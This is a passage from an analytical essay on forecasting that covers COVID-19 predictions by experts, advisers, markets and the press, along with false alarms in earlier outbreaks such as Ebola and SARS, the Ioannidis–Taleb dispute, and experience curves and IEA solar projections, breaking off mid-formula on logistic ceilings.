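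They were better at expressing uncertainty. Their combined 90% ranges contained the true number of cases in all thirteen surveys, which suggests the ranges were, if anything, too wide. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they put the chance of more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year at about 45%. Their central forecasts in five surveys ranged from 150,000 to 250,000 deaths, and the recorded total was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000.

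When something grows exponentially, a forecast can be far too low and still be only days behind. A blog post, *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert*, describes a March survey in which experts predicted an average of about 20,000 US cases by a date when the country had 122,653. The forecast was too low by a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. At the rate US cases were then growing, that was a delay of about eight days, which is still a long time for a hospital that is about to fill up.

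In Britain, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, surveyed 140 experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, along with 2,086 members of the public. The survey ran mainly from 7 to 12 April, two weeks into the lockdown, so it says little about who saw the pandemic coming. The figures below are for the UK in 2020:

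| | Experts (median) | Public (median) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |

The public thought the disease was far rarer and far deadlier than it was. The experts were roughly right about how deadly it was but expected the virus to infect fewer people than it did. Both groups gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number of deaths, but only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's did. Recchia and colleagues also cite a German survey from mid-March, in which deaths passed the median guess for the end of the year within 16 days.

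### Three days or six

By 12 March Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people then could not conceive how quickly such small numbers would become very large. His account matches what psychologists have found in laboratory studies of exponential growth, but it is also flattering to an adviser because it attributes the error to other people.

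The advisers had also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee that their advice changed because the doubling time turned out to be three days instead of six or seven. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows 25-fold in two weeks, while one that doubles every six or seven days grows only four- or five-fold. Even a minister who understood exponential growth perfectly would have badly underestimated the epidemic's growth using the slower figure.

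Vallance said the advisers changed their estimate of the doubling time to three days on 16 or 18 March. *Patrick Vallance's faulty memory* (2020), a blog post that quotes his testimony, disputes this. The minutes of the advisers' meetings date the change to 23 March, the day Boris Johnson announced the lockdown. If the minutes are right, the advisers were using too slow a rate for most of another week. Yet on 3 February SPI-M-O had put the doubling time around Wuhan at three to five days. It reasonably cautioned that Britain might differ, but the virus could have spread faster there as well as slower.

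### Investors and newspapers

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record high on 19 February. It had fallen about 13% by 28 February and reached its lowest point, 34% below the record, on 23 March. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex, dates the record to 12 February, which is correct for a different index, the Dow Jones. It also places the real plunge in mid-March, but investors had already reacted sharply in the last week of February. They reacted later than the epidemiologists, but well before most Western governments closed anything.

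Alexander treats the record high as a sign that the market had missed the pandemic, but it only rules out that investors thought a disaster was likely. They could still have thought one was possible, because a share price is an average over possible futures. If investors had thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cut share values by a third, prices should have dropped by only about 3%, which good news elsewhere could easily have cancelled out.

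Some journalism from those weeks has aged terribly. Alexander lists a Vox tweet that asked whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No", a *Daily Beast* complaint that flu was the real threat, and a *New York Times* piece headlined "The pandemic panic". The journalists' usual defence is that they were passing on what experts told them. Alexander accepts it, but he asks how confident those experts were, since a 10% chance of a catastrophe would have been a headline in itself. (He argues that the main failure was in how people acted on such odds.)

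A list of bad headlines is weak evidence about the press as a whole. On 2 February the *New York Times* also reported that the virus looked "increasingly like a pandemic".

### Who gave warnings, and on what evidence

The earliest public warnings came from epidemiologists who had measured the outbreak, including Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial and Gabriel Leung's in Hong Kong. By mid-February, Marc Lipsitch of Harvard was telling the *Wall Street Journal* that a pandemic was likely and that, if one happened, 40 to 70% of people worldwide might catch the virus within a year (Daily Kos, *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19*). Both the journalists who dismissed the danger and the people who feared it could find experts to quote.

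Most of the well-known amateurs relied on the same published evidence. Alexander passes on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of people who were right about the virus on Twitter, including Bill Gates, the investors Balaji Srinivasan and Paul Graham, the economist Robin Hanson, the sociologist Nicholas Christakis and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Aaronson drew up the list from memory after the event, and nobody made a matching list of equally clever people who had been calm, so it can't show that such people are good at spotting pandemics.

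Some of the best warnings gave modest probabilities. On 26 January, *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2% and urged readers to prepare. The advice was good, even though COVID-19 killed far fewer people than that in its first year.

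Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but still could be, and she later wrote another article telling readers to buy food and supplies. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called preparing a civic duty that same month, and she was among the first prominent journalists to say that masks would probably help. Both thought the evidence did not justify telling people that the worst wouldn't happen, though neither claimed to know that it would.

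### Were the rationalists early?

In his post of 27 February, Falkovich credited the rationalist community with seeing the danger while the press, the markets and the government ignored it. He said rationalists were discussing reproduction numbers on Twitter in January, and several in Silicon Valley were seriously preparing and cancelling large gatherings by early February. He called the virus the best test since Bitcoin of whether rationalists could do much better than common sense.

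A member of the community later checked this against what the *New York Times* had published that month. The paper ran about 85 articles on the virus in the first week of February. Most covered first cases in new places, stranded cruise passengers and other human stories, and he thought only two would have helped a reader foresee the pandemic. It ran 85 more the next week and 65 the week after. In the five days from 23 to 27 February it ran 108, and by then it was reporting that the virus had reached American communities, that a pandemic was coming and that schools might close.

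The reviewer concluded that Falkovich's post roughly matched the *Times*'s coverage. He thought it was still useful because it told people they ought to prepare, while the *Times* mostly reported what was happening, and because it came from someone they trusted. He was more impressed by Falkovich's decision to sell a tenth of his shares after a discussion on 17 February, two days before the S&P 500 reached a record high.

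A more hostile critic argued that the general public had been worried in January. In a Morning Consult poll of Americans from 24 to 26 January, 37% were very concerned about the virus. In an Ipsos poll of Canadians a day or two later, 49% called it a threat to the world, 30% to Canada and 16% to themselves and their families. Shops in some North American cities had sold out of masks. On 31 January the US government declared a public health emergency and ordered travellers returning from the worst-hit part of China into quarantine. The critic claimed only that nobody had shown rationalists were faster than everyone else, not that they had been clearly slower.

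A defender replied that the critic had picked the alarming reports and left out the many reassuring ones. He pointed to rationalists' own warnings from late January and found it hard to believe that rationalists had been slower than Western officials or the public. He agreed that the polls were the strongest evidence against him, and that people and officials in Taiwan had done better than the rationalists.

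The polls are less damaging than they first appear. People can tell a pollster they are very concerned without doing anything about it, and the critic acknowledged that surprisingly many people in the American poll were worried about Ebola and Zika too. Buying a month's food or selling shares is better evidence of belief, but nobody surveyed how many rationalists did either, or compared them with similar people outside the community. Some rationalists gave clear warnings in January, but nobody has shown that the community as a whole was early. Falkovich's post, the most famous example cited for that claim, appeared in a week when share prices were already falling and the *Times* was writing about a pandemic.

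### What hindsight adds

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the British inquiry, said that "February 2020 was a lost month". RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) reports her finding that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, restrictions before 16 March, when the government first advised people to keep their distance, might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

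Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two critics of the inquiry, object that the figure of 23,000 comes from a model of what might have happened and cannot be proved (quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They are right that the exact number depends on the model, but a week's delay would have led to many more deaths under any plausible one. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows five-fold in a week, so stopping it a week earlier could in principle prevent up to 80% of the deaths. The inquiry's estimate of 48% is well below that, presumably because people had already begun to avoid one another after 16 March.

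It is harder to say what a reasonable person should have believed in early February. China had just shown that a government could bring the reproduction number below 1, SARS had died out despite a similar initial reproduction number, and nobody knew how much the virus spread before symptoms. Because we now know what happened, the warnings look more certain than the people who gave them were.

Some of the failure could be seen at the time. SPI-M-O warned on 3 February that accurate forecasts for Britain would take weeks, not days, once the virus was spreading widely there. With a doubling time of three to five days, an outbreak grows 18-fold to 128-fold in three weeks, so a government that waited for good British data would get them far too late to use them. Less reliable data from China were already available. By 27 February, the counts outside China pointed to a very large pandemic by the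 middle of March. Britain locked down 25 days after that date, on 23 March.

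## Would the same reasoning have raised false alarms in other outbreaks?

In late February 2020, anyone who projected the COVID-19 case counts forward could have predicted the date of the 200,000th case to within a few days. That success counts for less if the same method would also have predicted disasters that never came. In 2014 it projected more than half a million cases of Ebola in West Africa, but the epidemic ended at 28,610. SARS grew quickly in 2003 and then died out. H1N1 flu spread around the world in 2009, but it killed far fewer people than officials had feared. H5N1 bird flu has worried experts since 1997, but it did not start spreading easily between people in the two decades that followed.

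### Ebola and the 1.4 million cases

According to Chaumont, the largest Ebola outbreak before 2014 infected 425 people in Uganda. West Africa had reported 3,685 cases by the end of August 2014, though anyone who relied on the earlier record would have expected the new outbreak to stay small.

The next month, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. Their projection was that, without a stronger response or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues suspected that only two in five cases were officially counted, and correcting for this raised the projection to 1.4 million.

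CDC's model sorts patients by how well isolated they are. According to *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015), a patient at home without isolation infects an average of 0.3 other people a day, one isolated in the community 0.03, and one in a treatment unit 0.02. Patients are infectious for six days, so an unisolated patient infects 1.8 people on average. With 18% of patients isolated, the starting point for Liberia, the average across all patients is about 1.5 and the epidemic grows. It stops growing once about half are isolated. At 70%, the average falls to roughly 0.65, and cases decline about as fast as they had risen.

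The same model therefore projected 1.4 million cases if nothing changed, and an epidemic that was nearly over if 70% of patients were isolated by late December. Delaying that effort by a month roughly tripled the projected peak in new cases per day, from 1,335 to 4,178.

The larger number made the headlines. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reported it along with CDC director Thomas Frieden's optimism that it would not come true. Zeynep Tufekci, who would later urge people to prepare for COVID-19, wrote that global institutions were failing and that nobody understood exponential growth. According to Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, she quoted a CDC prediction of a million cases by the end of 2014 and added, "Let that sink in." Even with the correction for unreported cases, the CDC's projection would not have reached a million until January.

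### Wrong, conditional or self-defeating?

A forecast can miss by this much for three reasons. It may have been wrong about how the disease spreads. It may have been conditional, describing what would happen if people did nothing, when in fact they did something. Or it may have been self-defeating, because it prompted the response that ended the epidemic. The final case count looks the same in each situation, but the timing and location of the cases can help to tell them apart. These are the CDC's figures for 27 December 2014:

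| | Forecast if nothing changed | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The forecast for Liberia was 28 times too high, while the one for Sierra Leone was slightly too low. In Liberia, weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before the CDC published its projection in the last week of that month. If those counts are right, the projection cannot have caused the decline. Earlier warnings may have helped, and so may fear among Liberians who had watched their neighbours die. In Sierra Leone, weekly cases kept rising until mid-November.

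The projection may still have helped end the epidemic sooner. In *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (2017), Chowell, Viboud and colleagues think that such dire estimates probably prompted the strong international response. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about motives, and much of the help arrived after Liberia's epidemic had begun to shrink.

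The forecast applied only if conditions stayed the same, as Meltzer and colleagues said prominently. Liberia then gained treatment beds and safer burials, so the low count does not strictly refute the forecast. While conditions were still roughly unchanged, the model did well. Its forecasts about two weeks ahead were 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone. But two weeks is less than one doubling time, which is too short to show whether growth is exponential.

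In the West African Ebola epidemic, Chowell and colleagues found that cases in individual districts grew more slowly than exponentially from early on, before any large response. This was true even in Guéckédou, the part of Guinea where the epidemic probably began. More than 70% of infections may have passed within extended families, so each cluster soon had few new people left to infect. The national totals looked exponential because outbreaks kept starting in new districts.

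Slower growth of this kind makes a large difference over several months. Suppose cases rise with the square of time, from 1,000 in week 10 to 4,000 in week 20 and 9,000 in week 30. In week 10, cases are on course to double in about four weeks. A forecaster who assumes that they will keep doubling at that pace would predict about 28,000 cases in week 30, roughly three times the actual number.

Some of the slowdown in the districts came from people becoming more careful, which the CDC's condition covers. But infections also clustered in families, so the forecast would probably have been too high even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The modellers could not easily have seen this, because the district figures became public only in November. But they warned that projections should perhaps stop at about three months. Theirs ran for almost five, and at a 20-day doubling time the extra weeks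 multiply the total by about six.

Another 2014 model, *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola*, is harder to excuse as conditional, because it projected no peak by the end of the year even with better contact tracing and infection control. The real response went further, with safe burials and public campaigns, so the outcome isn't a clear test of this model either.

Alexander does not count Tufekci's warning as a failed prediction. He suggests that people like her may have helped to contain the epidemic, and he stresses that she said it might become a disaster, so the world should prepare. The second defence is stronger, given when cases began to fall in Liberia. She had good reason to call for preparation, but the projection was poor evidence that a million cases were likely.

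### SARS, bird flu and swine flu

The doubling times in the table are approximate and cover the early phase of each outbreak. They are especially rough for SARS and H1N1, where they are calculated from the number of people each case infected and the time between one case and the next.

| Outbreak | Early doubling time | Main route | Spread before symptoms | What stopped it or limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
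| SARS, 2003 | about 5 days | droplets and close contact, often in hospitals | very little | isolation and quarantine |
| H5N1, from 1997 | no sustained growth in people | contact with infected birds | little evidence, as human spread was rare | poor spread between people, plus poultry culls |
| H1N1, 2009 | about 3–5 days | droplets and close contact | some | low fatality rate and partial immunity in older people |
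| Ebola, 2014 | 15–40 days | body fluids, in homes, clinics and at funerals | practically none | isolation, safe burials and caution |
| COVID-19, 2020 | about 3–7 days | droplets and shared air | a great deal | no early containment in most countries |

Anyone who looked only at growth would have overestimated how far SARS would spread. A hundred cases that double every five days become about 400,000 in two months, but the whole outbreak infected about 8,000 people. Patients were most infectious in their second week of illness, when most were already in hospital, so isolating them stopped most of the spread.

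H5N1 never had a growth curve to extrapolate. The alarm came from its severity, since more than half of the roughly 860 people known to have caught it between 2003 and 2019 died. In 2005 David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response, said that a flu pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people. He was warning about what might happen if the virus adapted to humans. The years without an H5N1 pandemic are some evidence that such adaptation is difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible.

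H1N1 spread almost everywhere, as a growth forecast would have predicted, but the forecasts of deaths were too high. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) cites a British forecast of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths. The actual number was 457, so even the bottom of the range was almost seven times too high. A figure like 65,000 results if 30% of the population falls ill and 0.35% of those people die, and early fatality rates often leave out mild cases, which makes the rates too high.

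### What set COVID-19 apart

COVID-19 combined features that the other outbreaks had separately. It spread between strangers about as readily as flu, it killed a much larger share of the people it infected than H1N1 did, and people without symptoms could pass it on.

By the end of January 2020, sustained spread between people had already ruled out a close comparison with H5N1. The doubling time and the respiratory route made Ebola a poor comparison too. It was much harder to tell whether the outbreak would be more like SARS, which isolation had stopped, or H1N1, which nothing had stopped. That depended on how much the virus spread before symptoms appeared. Such spread was suspected in January, but its extent became clear only later. The fatality rate was also still uncertain.

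Someone who looked only at growth would therefore have raised false alarms over SARS and Ebola, and would have been right about the spread of H1N1 and COVID-19. These four outbreaks can't tell us how often such alarms are false, because they are famous and many smaller ones are forgotten. But both false alarms involved diseases whose patients were usually visibly ill by the time they were very infectious, so other people could find and isolate them.

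### Ioannidis and Taleb

In June 2020 John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and two statisticians argued that epidemic forecasting had a long record of failure and had now failed again. New York's governor had said the state might need 140,000 hospital beds for COVID-19, but 18,569 people were in hospital on 10 April. A hospital's model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month if Georgia reopened, but 896 people died.

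New York had locked down, so the forecast for it raises the same question as the CDC's Ebola projection. Georgia is a better example of a failed forecast because it did reopen, although many people there may have stayed home anyway. Ioannidis and colleagues also tested four models that predicted deaths just one day ahead. In most states, the predictions came within 10% of the true number less than a fifth of the time.

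Their list has weaknesses. It includes a forecast by Ashish Jha of Harvard that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. They doubted it because daily deaths had fallen by late June, but deaths did pass 200,000 that September. It also includes a range of 50 to 150,000 British deaths from mad cow disease, which contained the eventual number but was too wide to be much use. Ioannidis admits that he made a bad forecast himself. In April he predicted fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, and by 23 June there had been about 116,000.

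Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, thought both the forecasters and their critics were making a mistake. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), he, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that a single number is the wrong way to forecast a quantity with a *fat tail*, meaning one whose rare extremes dominate the average. Human height has no fat tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else of the same age, but epidemics can differ in size by a factor of thousands.

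*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The paper's fitted curve implies that, of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, about 46% kill over two million and 13% kill over twenty million. A toll ten times as large is less than four times as rare, so the largest epidemics contribute most to the average, and one more of them can change it greatly.

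Uncertainty about growth has a similar effect. Suppose 100 cases are equally likely to double every three days or every six. After 30 days there will be 102,400 cases or 3,200, an average of 52,800. Using the average growth rate, a doubling every four days, gives only about 18,100. Being less sure of the growth rate therefore raises the expected number of cases, which is why Taleb and colleagues reject waiting for better data as a safe default. They compare the situation to that of a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill and should get off before the plane takes off.

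Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the passenger may already be in the air, with a parachute that might have holes in it. Precautions also do harm. Hospitals that cleared beds for a wave of patients delayed cancer treatment, and some sent infected people to nursing homes. They ask how unlikely a catastrophe must be before Taleb would stop preparing for it, and whether he would also count the extreme risks of a lockdown. They also say he caricatured Ioannidis, who had supported short-term lockdowns in March while calling for data to decide how long they should last.

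Ioannidis and colleagues also call the 72 epidemics a badly biased sample, because most small outbreaks are missing from the historical record. Taleb and colleagues answer that they were studying large epidemics on purpose, and that random subsets of 30 gave similar results. Taleb has the better case on the shape of the tail, since missing small outbreaks hardly affect a curve fitted to outbreaks that killed more than 200,000 people. But Ioannidis is more convincing on what to expect from a new outbreak. SARS isn't in the sample because it killed fewer than 1,000 people, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often an outbreak that looks like SARS becomes a catastrophe.

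Ioannidis and colleagues say that serious modellers already give a full range of probabilities instead of one number. That is the right aim, but later evidence shows it is hard to achieve. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time while the major waves were growing, when people most needed the forecasts.

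Taleb and colleagues add that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy if people acted on it. They give the example of Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious-disease adviser, who warned in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day if the country did nothing. Infections did reach that level in November. The point is sound, but forecasters can use it to excuse a wrong forecast unless they state the condition in advance and somebody checks afterwards whether it held.

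### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

Taleb also dismissed superforecasting as a "masquerade", because its tournaments score yes-or-no questions and ignore how bad the outcome is. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that better probabilities and more caution are separate improvements. They illustrate this with approximate figures based on tournament results:

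| Share of real events caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm figures are the share of non-events that would set off a warning. More skilled forecasters raise fewer false alarms at every level of caution, but to catch 99% of real events, even superforecasters would have to issue warnings for 90% of non-events. These figures come from questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that the advantage of skill may shrink towards zero for very rare events.

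They also argue that Taleb can't avoid estimating probabilities. He limits his rule to dangers that multiply and threaten whole societies, but someone still has to decide which new outbreaks belong in that class, and SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 all looked as if they might. Taleb would act early, using measures that can be repeated many times with little expense or disruption, such as masks and quarantine for travellers. Ioannidis also favours masks, hygiene and early testing, so in practice he and Taleb disagree mostly about long lockdowns, where a false alarm does far more harm.

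## Can past trends show which technologies will change fast?

Many technologies have decades of recorded prices, so researchers can test a forecasting method by applying it to the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. These tests show that a technology that has been getting cheaper for years will probably keep getting cheaper at a similar rate. Trends are much less useful for predicting where growth will stop, and they rarely give warning of a true jump.

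### Experience curves

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. This is the *experience curve*, or Wright's law, and the percentage is the *learning rate*. As a formula,

cost = C × (x/X)^(−b)

where C is the cost when cumulative production stood at X, x is cumulative production now, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32 and each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost. Ten doublings multiply production by 1,024 and cost by 0.8¹⁰, which brings it down to about 11% of where it started.

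The time this takes depends on how fast production grows. The energy that solar panels supply grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, according to Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. If cumulative production grows that fast, it doubles every 1.9 years, and ten doublings take 19 years. At 5% a year, they take 142 years. The costs of two products with the same learning rate can therefore fall at very different speeds.

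A rival rule extends Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under this rule, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. Wright's law also gives a steady yearly fall when production grows exponentially, which makes the two rules hard to tell apart. For example, if production grows by 44% a year and the learning rate is 20%, Wright's law gives a fall of about 11% a year. The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year after 1980.

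The difference between Wright's law and Moore's law matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. Under Wright's law, buying more of it now brings the price down sooner, while under Moore's law the price falls with time anyway, so the government could wait. It is hard to tell from past data which law holds, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

### Testing the curves on the past

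Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law a close second. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and that when one of the two was badly wrong, the other usually was too.

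Nagy and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost. The square root of that error rose by about 0.025 with each extra year they forecast ahead, so the error increased by more each year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

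Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow. They assumed that a technology's cost falls by a constant average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

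The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that grows the further the forecaster extends it. When the trend is estimated from only five yearly changes, the second term exceeds the first in forecasts more than five years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using six years of prices to predict up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicts, but it underestimated their size until Farmer and Lafond allowed for good years tending to follow good years. The table shows their full method applied to solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the typical error of the forecast.

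| Years after 2013 | Central forecast, per watt | Typical error, up or down | Chance that the price has not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 cents | factor of 1.2 | 26% |
| 5 | 50 cents | factor of 1.6 | 14% |
| 10 | 30 cents | factor of 2.1 | 8% |
| 20 | 11 cents | factor of 3.2 | 4% |

The exact price of solar panels is harder to predict further into the future, but it is easier to predict whether they will be cheaper than today, because twenty years of steady improvement outweighs most runs of bad luck.

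These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which ones to remove. The study also included only technologies with years of published prices, which rules out most inventions that failed early. Way and colleagues believe that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The long record of falling costs for solar panels is therefore good evidence about their future costs, but two years of falling costs would be weak evidence about the future costs of a new invention.

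The forecasts can err in either direction. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecasts made more than about eleven years ahead had predicted. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than experts, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to predict.

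### Solar power and the official scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios for each source of power in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. For years these scenarios included far too little solar. The outlooks from 2002 to 2010 had the world adding 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, but it added 50 GW, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, but researchers without that interest found the same pattern.

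The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey explains that each solar outlook started from the latest installation figures and then held annual installations roughly flat, so the next one had to start from a higher figure (Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*). Installing the same amount every year makes total capacity grow in a straight line. The scenarios therefore resembled the guesses of people who underestimate exponential growth, even though they came from a large computer model.

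Projections of cost were also too cautious. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a cost that falls by 2.6% a year drops to 77% of its original level, while one that falls by 15% a year drops to 20%.

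Way and colleagues put much of the blame on limits that modellers added by hand, such as a minimum price below which solar could never fall. The limits were there because many of the models calculate the cheapest energy system as if future costs were known exactly, and without limits they would show solar growing faster than any real industry could build it. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the supposed minimum.

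The IEA replies that its scenarios show only where current policies would lead and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of a single scenario, because if governments later add subsidies, installations should exceed a projection that assumed no new ones, just as Ebola cases fell below a projection that assumed no response.

That defence is weaker when a whole series of scenarios misses in the same direction. According to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), a study of the outlooks found that even the most ambitious scenarios had vastly underestimated solar. pv magazine reports that the study also found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the agency's methods worked for a quantity that changes slowly.

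The IEA's explicit forecasts had the same fault. After the world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity in 2015, the agency forecast additions of 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018 (Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*). Instead, additions set a new record every year up to 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The agency did revise its forecasts upwards. In 2021, its forecast for that year was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier, partly because the pandemic had done less harm than it expected (Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021)).

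By the end of 2025 the world had about 2,800 GW of solar capacity. In November 2026 the IEA expected annual installations to fall to 547 GW that year, from 634 GW in 2025, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). Installations had grown by about 12% in 2025, and extending that growth for another year would have given a forecast of 710 GW, 30% above the IEA's figure. The research company BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW in August, but later cut its forecast to 556 GW.

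Both organisations mainly blame China, which installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. China began requiring solar producers to sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. It is unclear whether this is a pause or the start of a plateau. SolarPower Europe, a trade body that expected a smaller fall, said in June that this was not a structural slowdown, since installations were still growing in every other region (pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026)). BloombergNEF is less confident, because several large markets are close to saturation and their solar plants must switch off more often to avoid overloading the grid.

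The IEA forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is about 600 GW a year, so the agency is again predicting flat installations. Its forecasting record is a reason to doubt this, but this time the predicted plateau has an identified cause, and BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 is only slightly higher.

If the IEA's forecast is right, the next few years will help to show whether Wright's law or Moore's law better predicts the cost of solar power. Adding 3,600 GW to the existing 2,800 GW would be only 1.2 doublings of capacity. Costs would fall by 23% under Wright's law, assuming a 20% drop with each doubling, but by 47% over six years under Moore's law, assuming a 10% drop each year.

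### Why some trends stopped

Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar has in recent decades, but it did not get cheaper. American nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive over several decades, and experts' cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond mention the cost of making power stations cleaner and safer as a possible reason. The way reactors are built probably contributed too. Each one is a huge construction project that takes years, often to a new design, so builders have fewer chances to improve their methods than solar manufacturers, who make millions of identical panels and can improve the process every month.

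Fast growth in the use of a technology is therefore weak evidence that its cost will fall. Coal is another example, since its price has had no long-run trend in 150 years. Mining methods improved enormously, but miners used up the easiest seams first, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. (Carbon capture, which has had fifty years of commercial use, hasn't become cheaper either.)

AI Impacts found that the air speed record rose by about 16 mph a year until 1956, and then by an average of 129 mph a year. In 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane flew at about 2,190 mph, and no jet has officially beaten that record since. If the record had kept rising by even 16 mph a year, it would now be about 3,000 mph. Part of the reason it stopped is that air resistance at such speeds heats the aircraft, and overcoming it takes a great deal of fuel. People also had less use for more speed once missiles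 and satellites had taken over much of the work of fast military planes, and many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Progress had sped up only twenty years before the 1976 record, so the recent acceleration did not show that the trend would last.

Lack of demand can stop a trend long before physical limits do. British warships grew at an accelerating rate until the 1860s, and the passenger ship *Great Eastern*, launched in that period, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace recounts that it lost money for years and never filled its holds. Nobody built a ship that was larger by many measures for another forty years.

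### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

A forecaster might hope to see a limit coming by fitting a logistic curve. Three measurements at equal intervals are enough to fix such a curve exactly. If u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the reciprocals of the measurements (1 divided by each), the ceiling K is given by

1/K = (u₀ × u₂ − u₁²) / (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

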